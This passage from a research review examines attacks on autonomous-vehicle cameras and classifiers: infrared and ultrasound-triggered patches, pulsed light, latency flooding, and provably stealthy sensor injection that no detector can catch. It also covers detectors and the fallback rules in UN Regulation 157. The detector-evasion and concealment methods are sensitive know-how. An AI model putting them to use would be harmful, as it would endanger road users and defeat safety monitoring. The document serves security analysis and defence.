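The remaining assumption is that the attacker can see the classifier's scores. Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need the victim's own classifier, because patterns made for one network often fool another. In their tests, 56% to 77% of these patterns also fooled a different classifier. But the tests counted any wrong label as a success, so they do not show that a chosen label carries over. An attacker without access to the scores may be able to cause only arbitrary errors.

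Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack. The infrared pattern adds edges and shapes that ordinary signs lack, so the detector splits the image into segments, counts them and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. On images from a stationary camera, about 2% of attacks got through and no clean sign set off an alarm. On images from a moving car, 25.3% got through, and about 16 of 476 clean images set off a false alarm. In simulation, the attack still worked more than 60% of the time against two standard defences, smoothing the image and training the classifier on attacked examples.

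The moving-car figure is the relevant one for a vehicle, but it may be optimistic. The researchers set the threshold using images from the same experiments, and set it much lower for the moving car (9 segments) than for the stationary camera (22). An attacker who knew about the detector could also try patterns with fewer pieces, although this lowered the success rate in simulation.

### When any error will do

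If the danger is a car driving through a junction, it hardly matters whether its software reads the stop sign as a speed limit, reads it as some other sign, or misses it. Eykholt and colleagues accept this, and reported untargeted rates because any failure to output the correct label "is still a safety risk". *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post that December by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), described new stickers aimed at a popular detector. The detector missed the stop sign in almost every frame and found it only when the camera was three or four feet away, too late for a car to react.

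Zimmer and colleagues' simulations support the objection. At 10 lux, their hiding attack worked on every test image, while turning a stop sign into a chosen speed limit worked on 76.4%. An attacker who only wants a car to run the stop sign has no reason to force a particular label. At 4,000 lux, the success rates were 15.1% for a chosen error and 67.9% for an arbitrary one, so a chosen error would have to be about 4.5 times as harmful to do as much damage on average.

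The case that a chosen error is the graver attack is stronger where missing information could not cause the same harm. If a car misses a speed limit sign, it will usually keep to its previous limit. If it reads a 50 sign as 80 and obeys, it will have about two and a half times as much energy in a crash. A false limit of 20 on a fast road could make it brake hard in front of other traffic. However, semantic denial of service can also bring a car to a stop, so braking is not unique to chosen errors. Text signs that steer vision-language models, which process images and words together, may give attackers further ways to choose an outcome. How often any of this would happen on real roads depends on how cars treat such readings, which only tests on commercial cars can settle.

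Arbitrary errors can also be harmless or easy to spot. In Kühr and colleagues' tests of the spinning display, the wrong label was most often "No Vehicles", a ban on entry, so a car that obeyed it at a stop sign would not drive on. The label also changed with the camera's distance. With the same pattern in front of a 30 km/h sign, one classifier's most common error was "Speed Limit 70" at 5 metres, "No Vehicles" at 10 and "No Passing" at 15. Software that compares a sign's label between frames could detect such changes. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' driving videos, by contrast, the chosen label held for all but one of 163 frames, and they expect such checks to do little against their attack.

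A stable, chosen label is therefore graver mainly for speed limits and similar signs, where the car has to act on what it reads and would drive as before if it missed the sign. A carmaker could reduce that danger by having the car obey the lower limit whenever the camera and the map disagree. This would block false high limits on mapped roads, but an attacker could still use a false low limit to make the car brake.

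## The case that concealment decides what an attacker can do

A road crew can end an attack by taking the bag off a stop sign, a driver by taking the wheel, and software by switching to a backup. Some security researchers therefore start by asking who will notice an attack. In their view, an attacker who needs a lasting effect has to hide it, and hiding it rules out much of what the attacker could otherwise do.

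The idea is best developed in control engineering, the study of systems that measure their own state and keep correcting it. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) holds that some of the most nefarious attacks are "those that evade detection". Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic explain in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) that many systems have recovery defences that start as soon as a detector reports an attack, so only an undetected attack avoids them. They fault earlier work on deceiving vehicles for ignoring this. They argue that most detectors would catch a patch designed purely for maximum disruption, and one detector easily caught a known attack that used black lines painted on the road.

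### Four ways to stay unnoticed

The infrared patterns described earlier are hidden because people cannot see light at that wavelength. Zimmer and colleagues, who designed them, contrast them with visible projections and stickers. A projector can put almost any picture on a sign, but passers-by can see the light, and a sticker leaves evidence behind. Infrared avoids both problems but gives the attacker far fewer colours.

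An ordinary adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes software misread a scene, works on every car that passes, so sooner or later a car with a countermeasure will expose it. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that stays hidden by doing nothing until the attacker aims ultrasound at a particular car. The sound disturbs the motion sensors that the camera uses to steady its image, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The patch works only with that kind of blur.

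In simulation, an attempt counted as a success only if the patch worked with the blur and had no effect without it. On average, the patch hid an object 88.4% of the time, created a phantom object 91.9% of the time and forced a chosen label 85.7% of the time. Success varied widely between targets. On one classifier, attempts to make the patch register as a traffic light succeeded more than 99% of the time, while attempts to make it register as a trolleybus succeeded 0.04% of the time. Blurs of other strengths and directions triggered the patch about 1% of the time. Simulated blur from ordinary driving never triggered it, and blur equivalent to 200–300 km/h triggered it 5.2% of the time.

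They also drove a small autonomous vehicle towards the patch at 5 km/h, with a smartphone as its camera. When they knew the detector, the patch hid a stop sign in every frame of the best 150-frame stretch and created a phantom one in 86.4% of frames in such a stretch. Blur without the patch hid the sign in only 3.3%. These figures come from the best stretch of each drive, so they overstate how well the attack worked overall. The sound also had to come from nearby. With the source at the roadside, phantom signs appeared in 98% of the best 50 frames at five metres and 48% at seven. The attack needs a camera with this kind of stabilisation, and Zhu and colleagues tested only what the software detected, not how a car would drive. They concede that an alert person might still find the patch odd, and that the sound source is noticeable at longer range.

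An attack can also stay in plain view and rely on looking ordinary. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on attacks against traffic signs, describes neural-network-generated patches that look like the graffiti common on real signs, and attacks that imitate shadows or natural wear. Zimmer and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the imitations often look unnatural enough to spot. Even convincing fake graffiti would still be on the sign for an investigator to find the next day.

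An attacker can hide an attack from software by keeping the falsified data statistically normal. Khazraei and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces a car's camera images with the ones it would record from a slightly different position in the lane. Every image shows an ordinary road, but the car's apparent position is false.

### Each extra demand leaves fewer attacks

Let A be the set of attacks that someone could carry out, H the ones that stay hidden from a given observer, and p(a) the success rate of attack a. Then

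max p(a) over A ∩ H ≤ max p(a) over A,

as with the nested sets of options that Gilmer and colleagues described. Requiring the attack to work in daylight as well, or from every distance, shrinks the set again. Demanding one specific error cannot raise any p(a) either. The best achievable success rate therefore never rises with an added demand. It stays level if the best attack already met that demand.

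*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows how steeply attack success can fall when attacks must be less visible. People rated real and altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The gap between the average ratings for real and altered images measures how visible an attack is. For each limit on that gap, the table gives, out of six attacks, the most successful one that stays within it.

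| Largest gap allowed | Best attack remaining | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Recolouring regions of the image | 92.2% |
| 2.5 points | Editing with an image generator | 45.2% |
| 2.0 points | Redrawing the picture with a generator | 42.8% |
| 1.5 points | Subtly sharpening edges and warping the background | 8.1% |
| 0.2 points | None | – |

Fazlija and colleagues treat a gap of up to 0.2 as unnoticeable, and all six attacks had gaps well above that. They also found no general correlation between visibility and success. One attack had the second-largest gap but succeeded only 30.8% of the time. The inequality still holds, because it concerns only the best attack within a limit. The percentages don't transfer to road signs, because the attacks altered photographs on a screen to cause any error in a single classifier.

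Stealth can also make a chosen error harder to force. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches designed to blend into a scene. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels caused some error 19.3% of the time and the chosen error 5.5% of the time. At 32 by 32 pixels, the rates were 97.8% and 93.8%. Requiring a particular label eliminated most of the successes with the small patch but few with the medium-sized one. An attacker who must keep the patch small to stay hidden therefore gives up more by seeking a chosen error than one who need not hide. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also notes that effective patches are often conspicuous, and that high contrast helps an attack but makes the patch look less natural.

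Kühr and colleagues put a spinning infrared display in front of signs. People can't see its light, and the attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next. With the lights off, two classifiers read the signs correctly in every image in the main tests. But the camera's shutter must stay open for at least one full turn of the display, or the camera records only part of the pattern. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for that, so Kühr and colleagues ran their tests indoors and at night, and they expect the attack to suit dawn or darkness. To address the infrared version's limits, they also built a prototype that uses visible light, which people can see.

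The inequality holds for a fixed set of attacks, but researchers keep adding to that set. Zimmer and colleagues, for example, forced a chosen label with infrared light. A defender who relies on today's trade-off between stealth and success assumes that nobody will find a better hidden attack.

### Visibility as a limit or a price

Let v(a) be how visible attack a is to a specified observer. An attacker can cap visibility and maximise p(a) subject to v(a) ≤ c. This suits cases where the observer will end the attack on noticing it. The attacker can instead penalise visibility by maximising p(a) − λv(a), where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. This suits an attacker who would like to avoid attention but can tolerate some. Zhu and colleagues used this kind of penalty to discourage a patch from departing from an innocuous picture, such as a cartoon character.

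Raising the price has the same effect as tightening the limit. Suppose a is the best attack at price λ and b the best at a higher price μ. Then

- p(a) − λv(a) ≥ p(b) − λv(b)
- p(b) − μv(b) ≥ p(a) − μv(a)

Adding these inequalities gives (μ − λ)(v(a) − v(b)) ≥ 0, so b is no more visible than a. Rearranging the inequality for λ gives p(a) − p(b) ≥ λ(v(a) − v(b)) ≥ 0, so b also succeeds no more often than a.

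All of this depends on having a sensible v. Researchers have usually taken the pixel distance between the original image x and the altered image x′,

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where i runs over every colour value in the image and p sets how heavily large changes count. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found that 27 of 32 papers they surveyed used it, half of those because other papers did.

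In a test of whether pixel distance matches human perception, 42 people strengthened an alteration to a photograph step by step until they could just see a difference. If it did, every kind of alteration would become noticeable at the same distance. On a photograph of a panda, with p = 1, people typically noticed a faint pattern across the whole image at a distance of about 1.07 million, and changes to 96 scattered pixels at about 8,900, 120 times smaller. Choosing another p doesn't remove the mismatch. On a photograph of a cat, two alterations each changed 288 colour values by equal steps, so at any given strength their distances were identical for every p. People typically noticed the change at a strength of 37 when it lay around the cat's eyes and 62 when it was scattered at random.

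The distance with p = 3 came closest to matching human perception but still varied a lot. Three other measures, including one based on a neural network's internal values, also failed to match it. Participants could flip back to the original photograph, so they presumably noticed more than someone walking past a stop sign, who has no original to compare it with.

Pixel distance can also overstate how different two pictures look. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slightly rotated or shifted picture looks almost the same to a person but is far from the original in pixel distance. A pixel limit can therefore exclude attacks that nobody would notice and admit ones that people spot at once. It also doesn't measure whether people would think a visible mark on a roadside stop sign was out of place.

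### How long an attack lasts

The damage from a lasting attack is roughly its error rate multiplied by the time until someone ends it. If 20 cars an hour misread a covered stop sign and a road crew uncovers it after 3 hours, the attack causes 60 errors. A subtle pattern on another sign that fools one car an hour would cause 48 errors in two days and would pass the covered sign's total only after 60 hours. Inspections every two days that always found the pattern would therefore keep it below 60 errors.

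The number of errors depends on how reliably the inspector finds the pattern. If the attacker starts just after an inspection and the inspector misses the pattern half the time, it lasts for two inspection rounds on average, or 96 hours, and causes 96 errors. To keep the average at or below 60, the inspector must find it at least 80% of the time. Someone checking by eye would not find an infrared pattern. An inspector driving past with a camera like those in the cars would see that pattern while its light was on, but would probably see nothing wrong with Zhu and colleagues' patch, which works only when the attacker triggers it.

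An attacker who wants one particular car to crash has to stay hidden only until that car arrives. Putting a bag over a road sign may be enough. This is consistent with the work of Gilmer and colleagues, who found no real attacker who strictly needed an indistinguishable change. Attacks can also continue after people notice them, as the repeated egging of Waymo's cars in Denver showed. Concealment matters most to an attacker who wants a single installation to keep working, or who faces an observer that can intervene within seconds, as a car's onboard software sometimes can.

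### Hiding from a detector

An anomaly detector compares incoming sensor data with what is normal. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* calls an attack "hidden" if it exactly reproduces the detector's usual alarm rate. This definition depends on the detector, so a better detector might still catch the attack. The total variation distance between the distributions of normal and attacked data limits how well any detector can tell them apart.

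Let P be the probability distribution of normal data and Q the distribution under attack, with densities p(y) and q(y). (These are densities of the data y, not success rates.) A detector amounts to a region R of possible data for which it raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(R) and its detection rate is Q(R), and for any choice of R

Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy.

The detector that reaches this limit raises an alarm whenever the data are more probable under attack than under normal operation. If TV is 0, no detector does better than guessing.

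Suppose a monitor reduces each frame to one number, such as average brightness, that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An attack shifts the mean by 0.5. Over n independent frames, TV = 2Φ(√n/4) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives the highest possible detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Frames | Largest gap between detection and false-alarm rates | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
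|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 16 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 95% |

A shift that is almost impossible to spot in one frame is therefore hard to miss after 64, which take about two seconds at 30 frames a second. Real frames are not independent, since the same glare or worn paint affects many in a row, so a detector on the road would need longer. Carmakers would also want far fewer false alarms, because a 1% rate on every batch of 64 frames means one roughly every three and a half minutes. For both reasons, an attacker could use a larger shift, or keep one up for longer, than the table suggests before being detected.

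The attacker can shrink the shift, but keeping the gap at 0.20 for an hour, or 108,000 frames, requires a shift of about 0.0015 standard deviations, which would be unlikely to change what the software reports. By contrast, if blinding a camera moves the average brightness by ten standard deviations, the limit exceeds 0.999999 after a single frame. An attacker who blinds a sensor cannot hide that from a monitor that checks its brightness, and must rely on the car responding badly or misidentifying the cause.

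### Attacks that no detector can catch

This arithmetic would not apply to an attacker who could make the vehicle go wrong while leaving the distribution of the data almost unchanged. Khazraei and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can ever do better than guessing, and ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε.

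Their method is easiest to see in a linear system. Let x be the true state of a car, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading. The state changes from one step to the next by

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where A describes how the car moves without steering, u is the steering command, B its effect, and w random disturbance. The attacker picks a tiny false offset s and lets it evolve as sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ. The camera images and other sensor readings that reach the software are then the ones that would come from the state e = x − s. Subtracting the two equations gives

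eₜ₊₁ = Aeₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

which is the equation of a car that nobody is attacking. The controller keeps e near zero, as on any other drive, and the detector receives data from what looks like a normal drive. The true state is x = e + s, so as s grows the car moves away from the lane centre.

The attack works only if s grows, which requires an unstable system, where small deviations get larger when nothing corrects them. The attack also needs a controller that reliably corrects what it detects. A system is therefore more exposed the faster it diverges without control and the better its controller brings it back. Accurate perception helps the attacker too. If the perception software makes large errors, the attack may no longer be guaranteed to stay hidden, but the car loses much of its ability to keep its lane.

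To turn this into a guarantee, Khazraei and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. An attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence between attacked and normal data never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.2 that limit is about 0.04, and it applies to the whole attack, not to each frame. An earlier definition let the divergence grow steadily with time, so a detector that observed for long enough could have caught an attack that met the definition.

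What the attacker can achieve depends on the system and on what the attacker knows during the attack. An attacker with an exact estimate of the car's true state can bring ε as close to zero as desired by starting from a small enough offset. In nonlinear systems, an attacker who knows only the equations of motion faces a trade-off, because pushing the car further makes the attack harder to hide. In linear systems, the attacker does not need the estimate.

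They simulated a car keeping its lane at 25 metres per second, starting with an offset of 1 millimetre and a heading error of 0.001 radians. By their linear model, the offset grows by 2.5 centimetres a second and reaches a metre after about 40 seconds. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised alarms as often after the attack began as before. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) extends the theory to a broader class of nonlinear systems and again finds the danger where a system is unstable without its controller and stable with it.

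The analysis makes the demanding assumptions that the attacker knows the system's dynamics in full, has the computing power to plan ahead, and can alter the other sensor readings to agree with the false images. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical tricks could produce such images and assume that the attacker alters the camera's images digitally, for instance by tampering with its firmware or its connection to the controller. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

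"No detector" also means no detector that relies on the data the attacker controls. A passenger would notice the car leaving its lane, and a sensor or map check that the attacker had not reached might detect it. This kind of concealment is therefore available mainly to an attacker already inside the vehicle's systems, not to one at the roadside. If a carmaker could guarantee that sensor data reach the software unaltered, it would stop the attacker assumed in these proofs. Roadside attackers would remain, but they would have to accept whatever shift their interference causes in the data.

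## Is a blocked sensor noticed, and does the vehicle respond safely?

By the detection bound in the previous section, blinding a camera changes the picture enough that a brightness monitor could catch it within a single frame. A real car can catch the attack if it has such a monitor and the attack changes what the monitor measures. The car must then respond sensibly to the alarm. Blocking attacks have caused both noisy failures, where something on board reacts, and silent failures, where the software carries on as though its input were good.

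### How software can tell that a sensor is blocked

A bag or a strip of tape over a lens removes nearly all the fine detail from the picture, so software can measure sharpness and raise an alarm when it drops sharply. Mud on part of the lens needs a different check. As the car moves, the scene slides across the picture while the mud stays on the same pixels, so an area that hasn't changed after several seconds of driving is probably blocked by something on the glass. This only works in a moving car, since at a red light most of the picture stands still. Tamper detection is easier on a fixed security camera because software can compare the current view with a stored one to detect whether someone has covered or turned it, while a car has no fixed view to store.

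Other checks concern exposure and timing. If the picture is still white at minimum exposure and gain, the camera is receiving more light than it can handle. A low sun or the end of a tunnel can briefly cause this too, so the software has to wait a little before raising an alarm. A frame-rate monitor counts the frames that arrive, regardless of what they show.

Comparing sensors can reveal problems even when each sensor appears to be working. If the radar detects a solid object 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong, though the two readings alone don't show which. Comparison is also limited by what each sensor can detect. Domeke and colleagues point out that when the camera fails, radar and lidar may still register a pedestrian but may not recover lane markings, the content of a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

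A car can also check how well its sensors detect objects, rather than look for particular faults. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without driver input. It requires continuous self-checks and gives the example of confirming that the system has detected, since starting, at least one object at or beyond the range its manufacturer declared. Dirt, glare or a misaligned radar would make the system fail this test. But passing it early in a drive is little help if someone dazzles a lens an hour later, and on an empty road there may be nothing at that distance to detect.

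### Pulsed light on eight cameras

Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack uses pulsed light to disrupt exposure merging. The pulses tend to fall more heavily on the long exposures, which capture shadows, than on the short ones, which capture bright areas. The exposures then contradict one another, and the merged image depends on how the manufacturer wrote the merging software.

They tested seven cameras in a dim room, with the light two metres away, and compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured strength. They tested an eighth device, the comma 3X, outdoors in a parked car. It runs OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. The table gives the indoor results relative to steady light.

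| Camera | Median change in brightness | Frames at least 80% darker | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +214% | 50.0% | Some frames collapse, others brighten |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −43% | 33.7% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159% | 0% | Brightening |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +351% | 0% | Brightening |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +318% | 0% | Brightening |
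| onn Indoor Camera | −5% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera | −42% | 1.0% | Mixed |

The last camera was a control that did not merge exposures. Even so, 27% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, so strong pulsed light can disturb a camera even without merging. Extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze.

The Wyze home security camera reacted visibly to the attack, with its low-visibility response coming on in 10 of 10 trials under pulsed light and in none of the controls. This response switches on a spotlight or infrared lamp, which is reasonable at nightfall but would not tell the owner that someone was interfering with the camera. The darkening was also less dramatic than "80% darker" sounds. The typical brightness value was 11.2 in the undisturbed room, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses, so the attack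 mostly made a lit room look like an unlit one.

On the iPhone, a monitor that checked every frame would have found half of them nearly black, while one using the median over a few seconds would have measured a brighter picture. The onn camera came closest to a silent failure because its overall picture dimmed by only about 5%, too little to trigger any sensible brightness alarm, while the contrast between the test object and its background fell by 49%.

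The parked-car test gave a similar result for a traffic cone. With the light three metres in front of the camera, the area around the cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. The full frame never lost half its brightness, and its median brightness rose by 87%, so an alarm for dark pictures would have stayed off. An alarm for sudden brightening might have gone off, but an oncoming car on full beam would also set it off. In the trials with a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, the target areas became brighter, with glare around them. The pedestrian trial also produced a dark band across the picture, but the pedestrian's measured contrast rose.

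OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object stood in the way, but under pulsed light it showed no path. This is a poor warning, because the driver has to notice that something is missing. Domeke and colleagues recorded only the displayed path. They do not attribute its absence to a particular part of the software, and because the car was parked, they could not learn how it would have steered or braked. The driver is the fallback in driver assistance, since United Nations rules for such systems leave supervision to the driver, so a lot depends on whether they are watching the road or trusting the screen.

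Software that checks each frame therefore tends to detect a total blackout, but partial interference may go unnoticed. Domeke and colleagues warn that a vehicle may keep relying on a corrupted camera stream if the data remain in a valid format and trigger no failure indicator.

### Dropping the bad exposure

The proposed defence checks each exposure before the merge. Software compares the exposure's brightness with that of a clean or recent reference. If the difference is large, the software discards the exposure or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the rest. This keeps the camera working, and it could also let the car record corruption that would otherwise go unnoticed.

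In a simulated night-time test, the defence caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error in the final picture fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. These results suggest that the true miss rate is probably below about 0.4%, but only for cases like these, in which the pulses corrupted only the longest of three exposures. Domeke and colleagues did not test an attack that corrupts two exposures at once. They also concede that an innocent change in lighting could trigger a rejection, which lowers picture quality.

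The defence's unoptimised prototype added about 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. A carmaker would have to make it much faster, or the defence itself would deprive the car of timely input. Commercial cameras also do not give access to their separate exposures, so only the camera's manufacturer could build the defence in.

### Signatures on a small vehicle

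If different attacks disturb different measurements, a monitor might be able to identify the type of attack as well as detect it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* looked for such differences. A small robot followed a track at one to two metres a second, using a neural network that turned camera images into steering. The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. They injected most of the attacks in software, assuming the attacker had already broken in, but used a real projector to create the false lane lines.

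| Attack | Steering deviation (study's own scale) | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 75% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | None |
| Images replaced by a synthetic road | 0.342 | 1% |
| Repeated small pixel changes, computed on board | 0.419 | 69% |
| Altered steering output | 0.723 | 0.3% |

Frame timing reveals the two denial-of-service attacks, and it can also reveal an attack meant to cause errors. Computing the pixel changes on the robot's own processor raised the processing time more than thirtyfold, a delay that an attack with a printed sticker would not cause.

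Steering is a weaker sign of an attack. The researchers measured deviation against the average steering in an unattacked run, but a car on an unfamiliar road has no such run to compare with, so a bend it has never driven would look like an attack. The steering values for projected lines and synthetic images also overlap, and both attacks left timing nearly normal, so it would be hard to tell them apart from these measurements. The altered steering output had a standard deviation almost as large as its mean.

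The researchers built no detector and tested no defence, so a signature here means a pattern in the logs. Dropped frames led to a timeout and an emergency response in only about 2% of trials, so the robot generally kept driving with a quarter of its normal frames. This did little harm at low speed. At 7.5 frames a second instead of 30, a robot moving at two metres a second travels 27 centimetres between frames, but a car at 108 km/h travels four metres.

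### When the picture is clear but late

A latency attack leaves every image bright and sharp but makes the software too slow to use it. Many object detectors first propose far more boxes than there are objects, then compare boxes in pairs to discard duplicates. In the worst case, n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 12.5 million for 5,000. A pattern that produces thousands of spurious boxes can therefore delay the whole system, and each box that survives adds to the tracker's work. SlowTrack, described earlier, exploits this by flooding the software with fake objects. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count increased latency as a model failure alongside misclassification, and treat it separately from what the vehicle then does.

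Checks on sharpness and exposure can't detect a delay, and a frame-rate monitor catches only some delays. Suppose ten frames are waiting in a queue, and the software processes one each time a new one arrives. The frame rate is still 30 a second, but every picture is a third of a second old by the time the car acts on it. At 108 km/h, the car travels ten metres in that time. To detect the delay, the software has to compare the time the camera took the picture with the time of the decision. The small-vehicle study recommends this check, along with discarding the oldest frames first when a queue builds up. An attacker at the roadside could not falsify the timestamps, though one who had broken into the software might be able to.

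Dropping old frames limits the delay but makes perception updates less frequent. Under a sustained attack, the car still has to detect when its view has become too poor to continue, and then start its fallback.

### What the rules require after an alarm

Under Regulation 157, losing one sensor counts as a failure. If a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as the system detects it. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in most cases no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane. After a severe failure the manoeuvre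 may begin at once, but the loss of a single sensor is severe only if something else also threatens safe operation.

A car that held the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h with a blocked sensor would cover about 360 metres during the ten-second warning and another 160 while braking, or roughly 520 metres in all. The same regulation requires a car certified for that speed to detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead. The system may slow down during the warning, but it must keep driving safely, so the rule in effect relies on the remaining sensors to cover for the lost one. A car that depended on a single forward camera would have trouble doing this.

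The ten seconds start when the car detects the failure, and the regulation's main text sets no limit on how long detection may take. If interference dims only the area around a cone, the countdown may never begin. For fog, spray and other conditions that reduce visibility, manufacturers describe their own strategies, such as slowing down or handing over control, and official assessors judge them. The clause closest to covering a forced misreading states that a single perception error without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", but most of the regulation uses "shall" rather than "should".

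The regulation also requires a recorder that logs when and why the car requested that the driver take over. The listed reasons include system failure, a planned or unplanned event, and an absent driver, but not outside interference. If an attacker dazzled a car's sensor, an investigator would learn to within a second when the car requested a takeover, but would probably find the cause recorded as a fault.

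This text has been in force since January 2023, and the Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among those that could change again in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving that month. The new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

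In meeting reports included in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafters explain that the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. That makes reporting important, but the draft's reporting requirements had a gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises an April proposal from the engineering body SAE, manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a safe enough state when it needed to, but not one that reached that state by stopping in a dangerous place or that caused a conflict with other traffic on the way.

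### The cost of a safe stop

Stopping protects against a crash caused by driving blind, but some attackers want the vehicle to stop. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco put cones on robotaxi bonnets to immobilise the cars, and better blockage detection would not have kept them moving.

The stop can also outlast the attack. Under Regulation 157, a car that has completed its minimum risk manoeuvre may not move off without manual input, and its automated system stays off until the next engine start. This is only a nuisance for an alert driver, who would usually have taken over before the car stopped. A driverless taxi would need remote staff or someone sent to the scene, so a few seconds of dazzle could block a lane for much longer.

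Robotaxis have also stopped in large numbers without an attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the replies. An attacker who made many cars ask for help at once might cause a similar backlog, although one person with a lamp could affect far fewer junctions than a power cut does.

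The most serious known case also happened in San Francisco, in October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In its recall filing, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the software was programmed to pull over after a side impact. No one had attacked the car, but the case matters for any fallback because choosing a safe place to stop also requires perception. A car that has lost part of its view must use its remaining sensor data to decide whether to stay put or cross a lane to the shoulder.

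Suppose a thousand robotaxis each drive 15 hours a day, and a blockage monitor wrongly stops a car once in every thousand hours of driving. That is 15 needless stops a day, or 105 a week. If one real attack happens each week, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. The operator will want to raise the threshold or make the monitor wait longer, but either change would make it easier to miss interference that dims one cone or delays the picture by a third of a second. Slowing down first and stopping only if the problem persists would make each false alarm less disruptive, so the operator could keep the monitor sensitive.

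## Do people notice visible interference?

Onboard monitors miss some interference, so people are often the only remaining check. A driver can take over, and a passer-by who sees a doctored sign could report it. Visibility hinders an attacker only if someone who sees the interference acts on it. Most researchers have instead tested whether people notice something odd in a picture.

### Cruise control with an altered camera feed

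In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both a simulated driver and real people. They attacked the adaptive cruise control in OpenPilot, the driver-assistance program from the parked-car test in the previous section. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead.

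The researchers' main attack assumes that the attacker can already read and change the live camera feed. In their experiments, they gained that access through a malicious software update. They suggest that a projector or a screen on the car ahead could have a similar effect, but they did not test either.

The attack adds a faint pattern to the part of the image that shows the car ahead and updates it as that car moves. The pattern makes the network overestimate the distance, so the cruise control speeds up. The attack starts only when the gap is already short and the attacked car is moving faster than the one ahead. Through the windscreen, the driver sees an ordinary car. The pattern appears only in the camera picture on the dashboard screen, so "visible" in this study means visible on that screen.

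Zhou and colleagues varied how heavily the attack penalised visible changes. They simulated a car travelling at 60 mph that started 75 metres behind a slower one, with no driver or emergency braking to intervene.

| Penalty on visibility | Overall size of the change (pixel distance, p = 2) | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | 0.086 | 99.2% |
| Middle | 0.128 | 100% |
| Lightest | 0.184 | 100% |

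Halving the size of the change reduced the attacker's success rate by less than one percentage point. But none of the three sizes changed any colour value by more than about 1.5% of its full range, so the comparison covers only attacks that were already hard to see.

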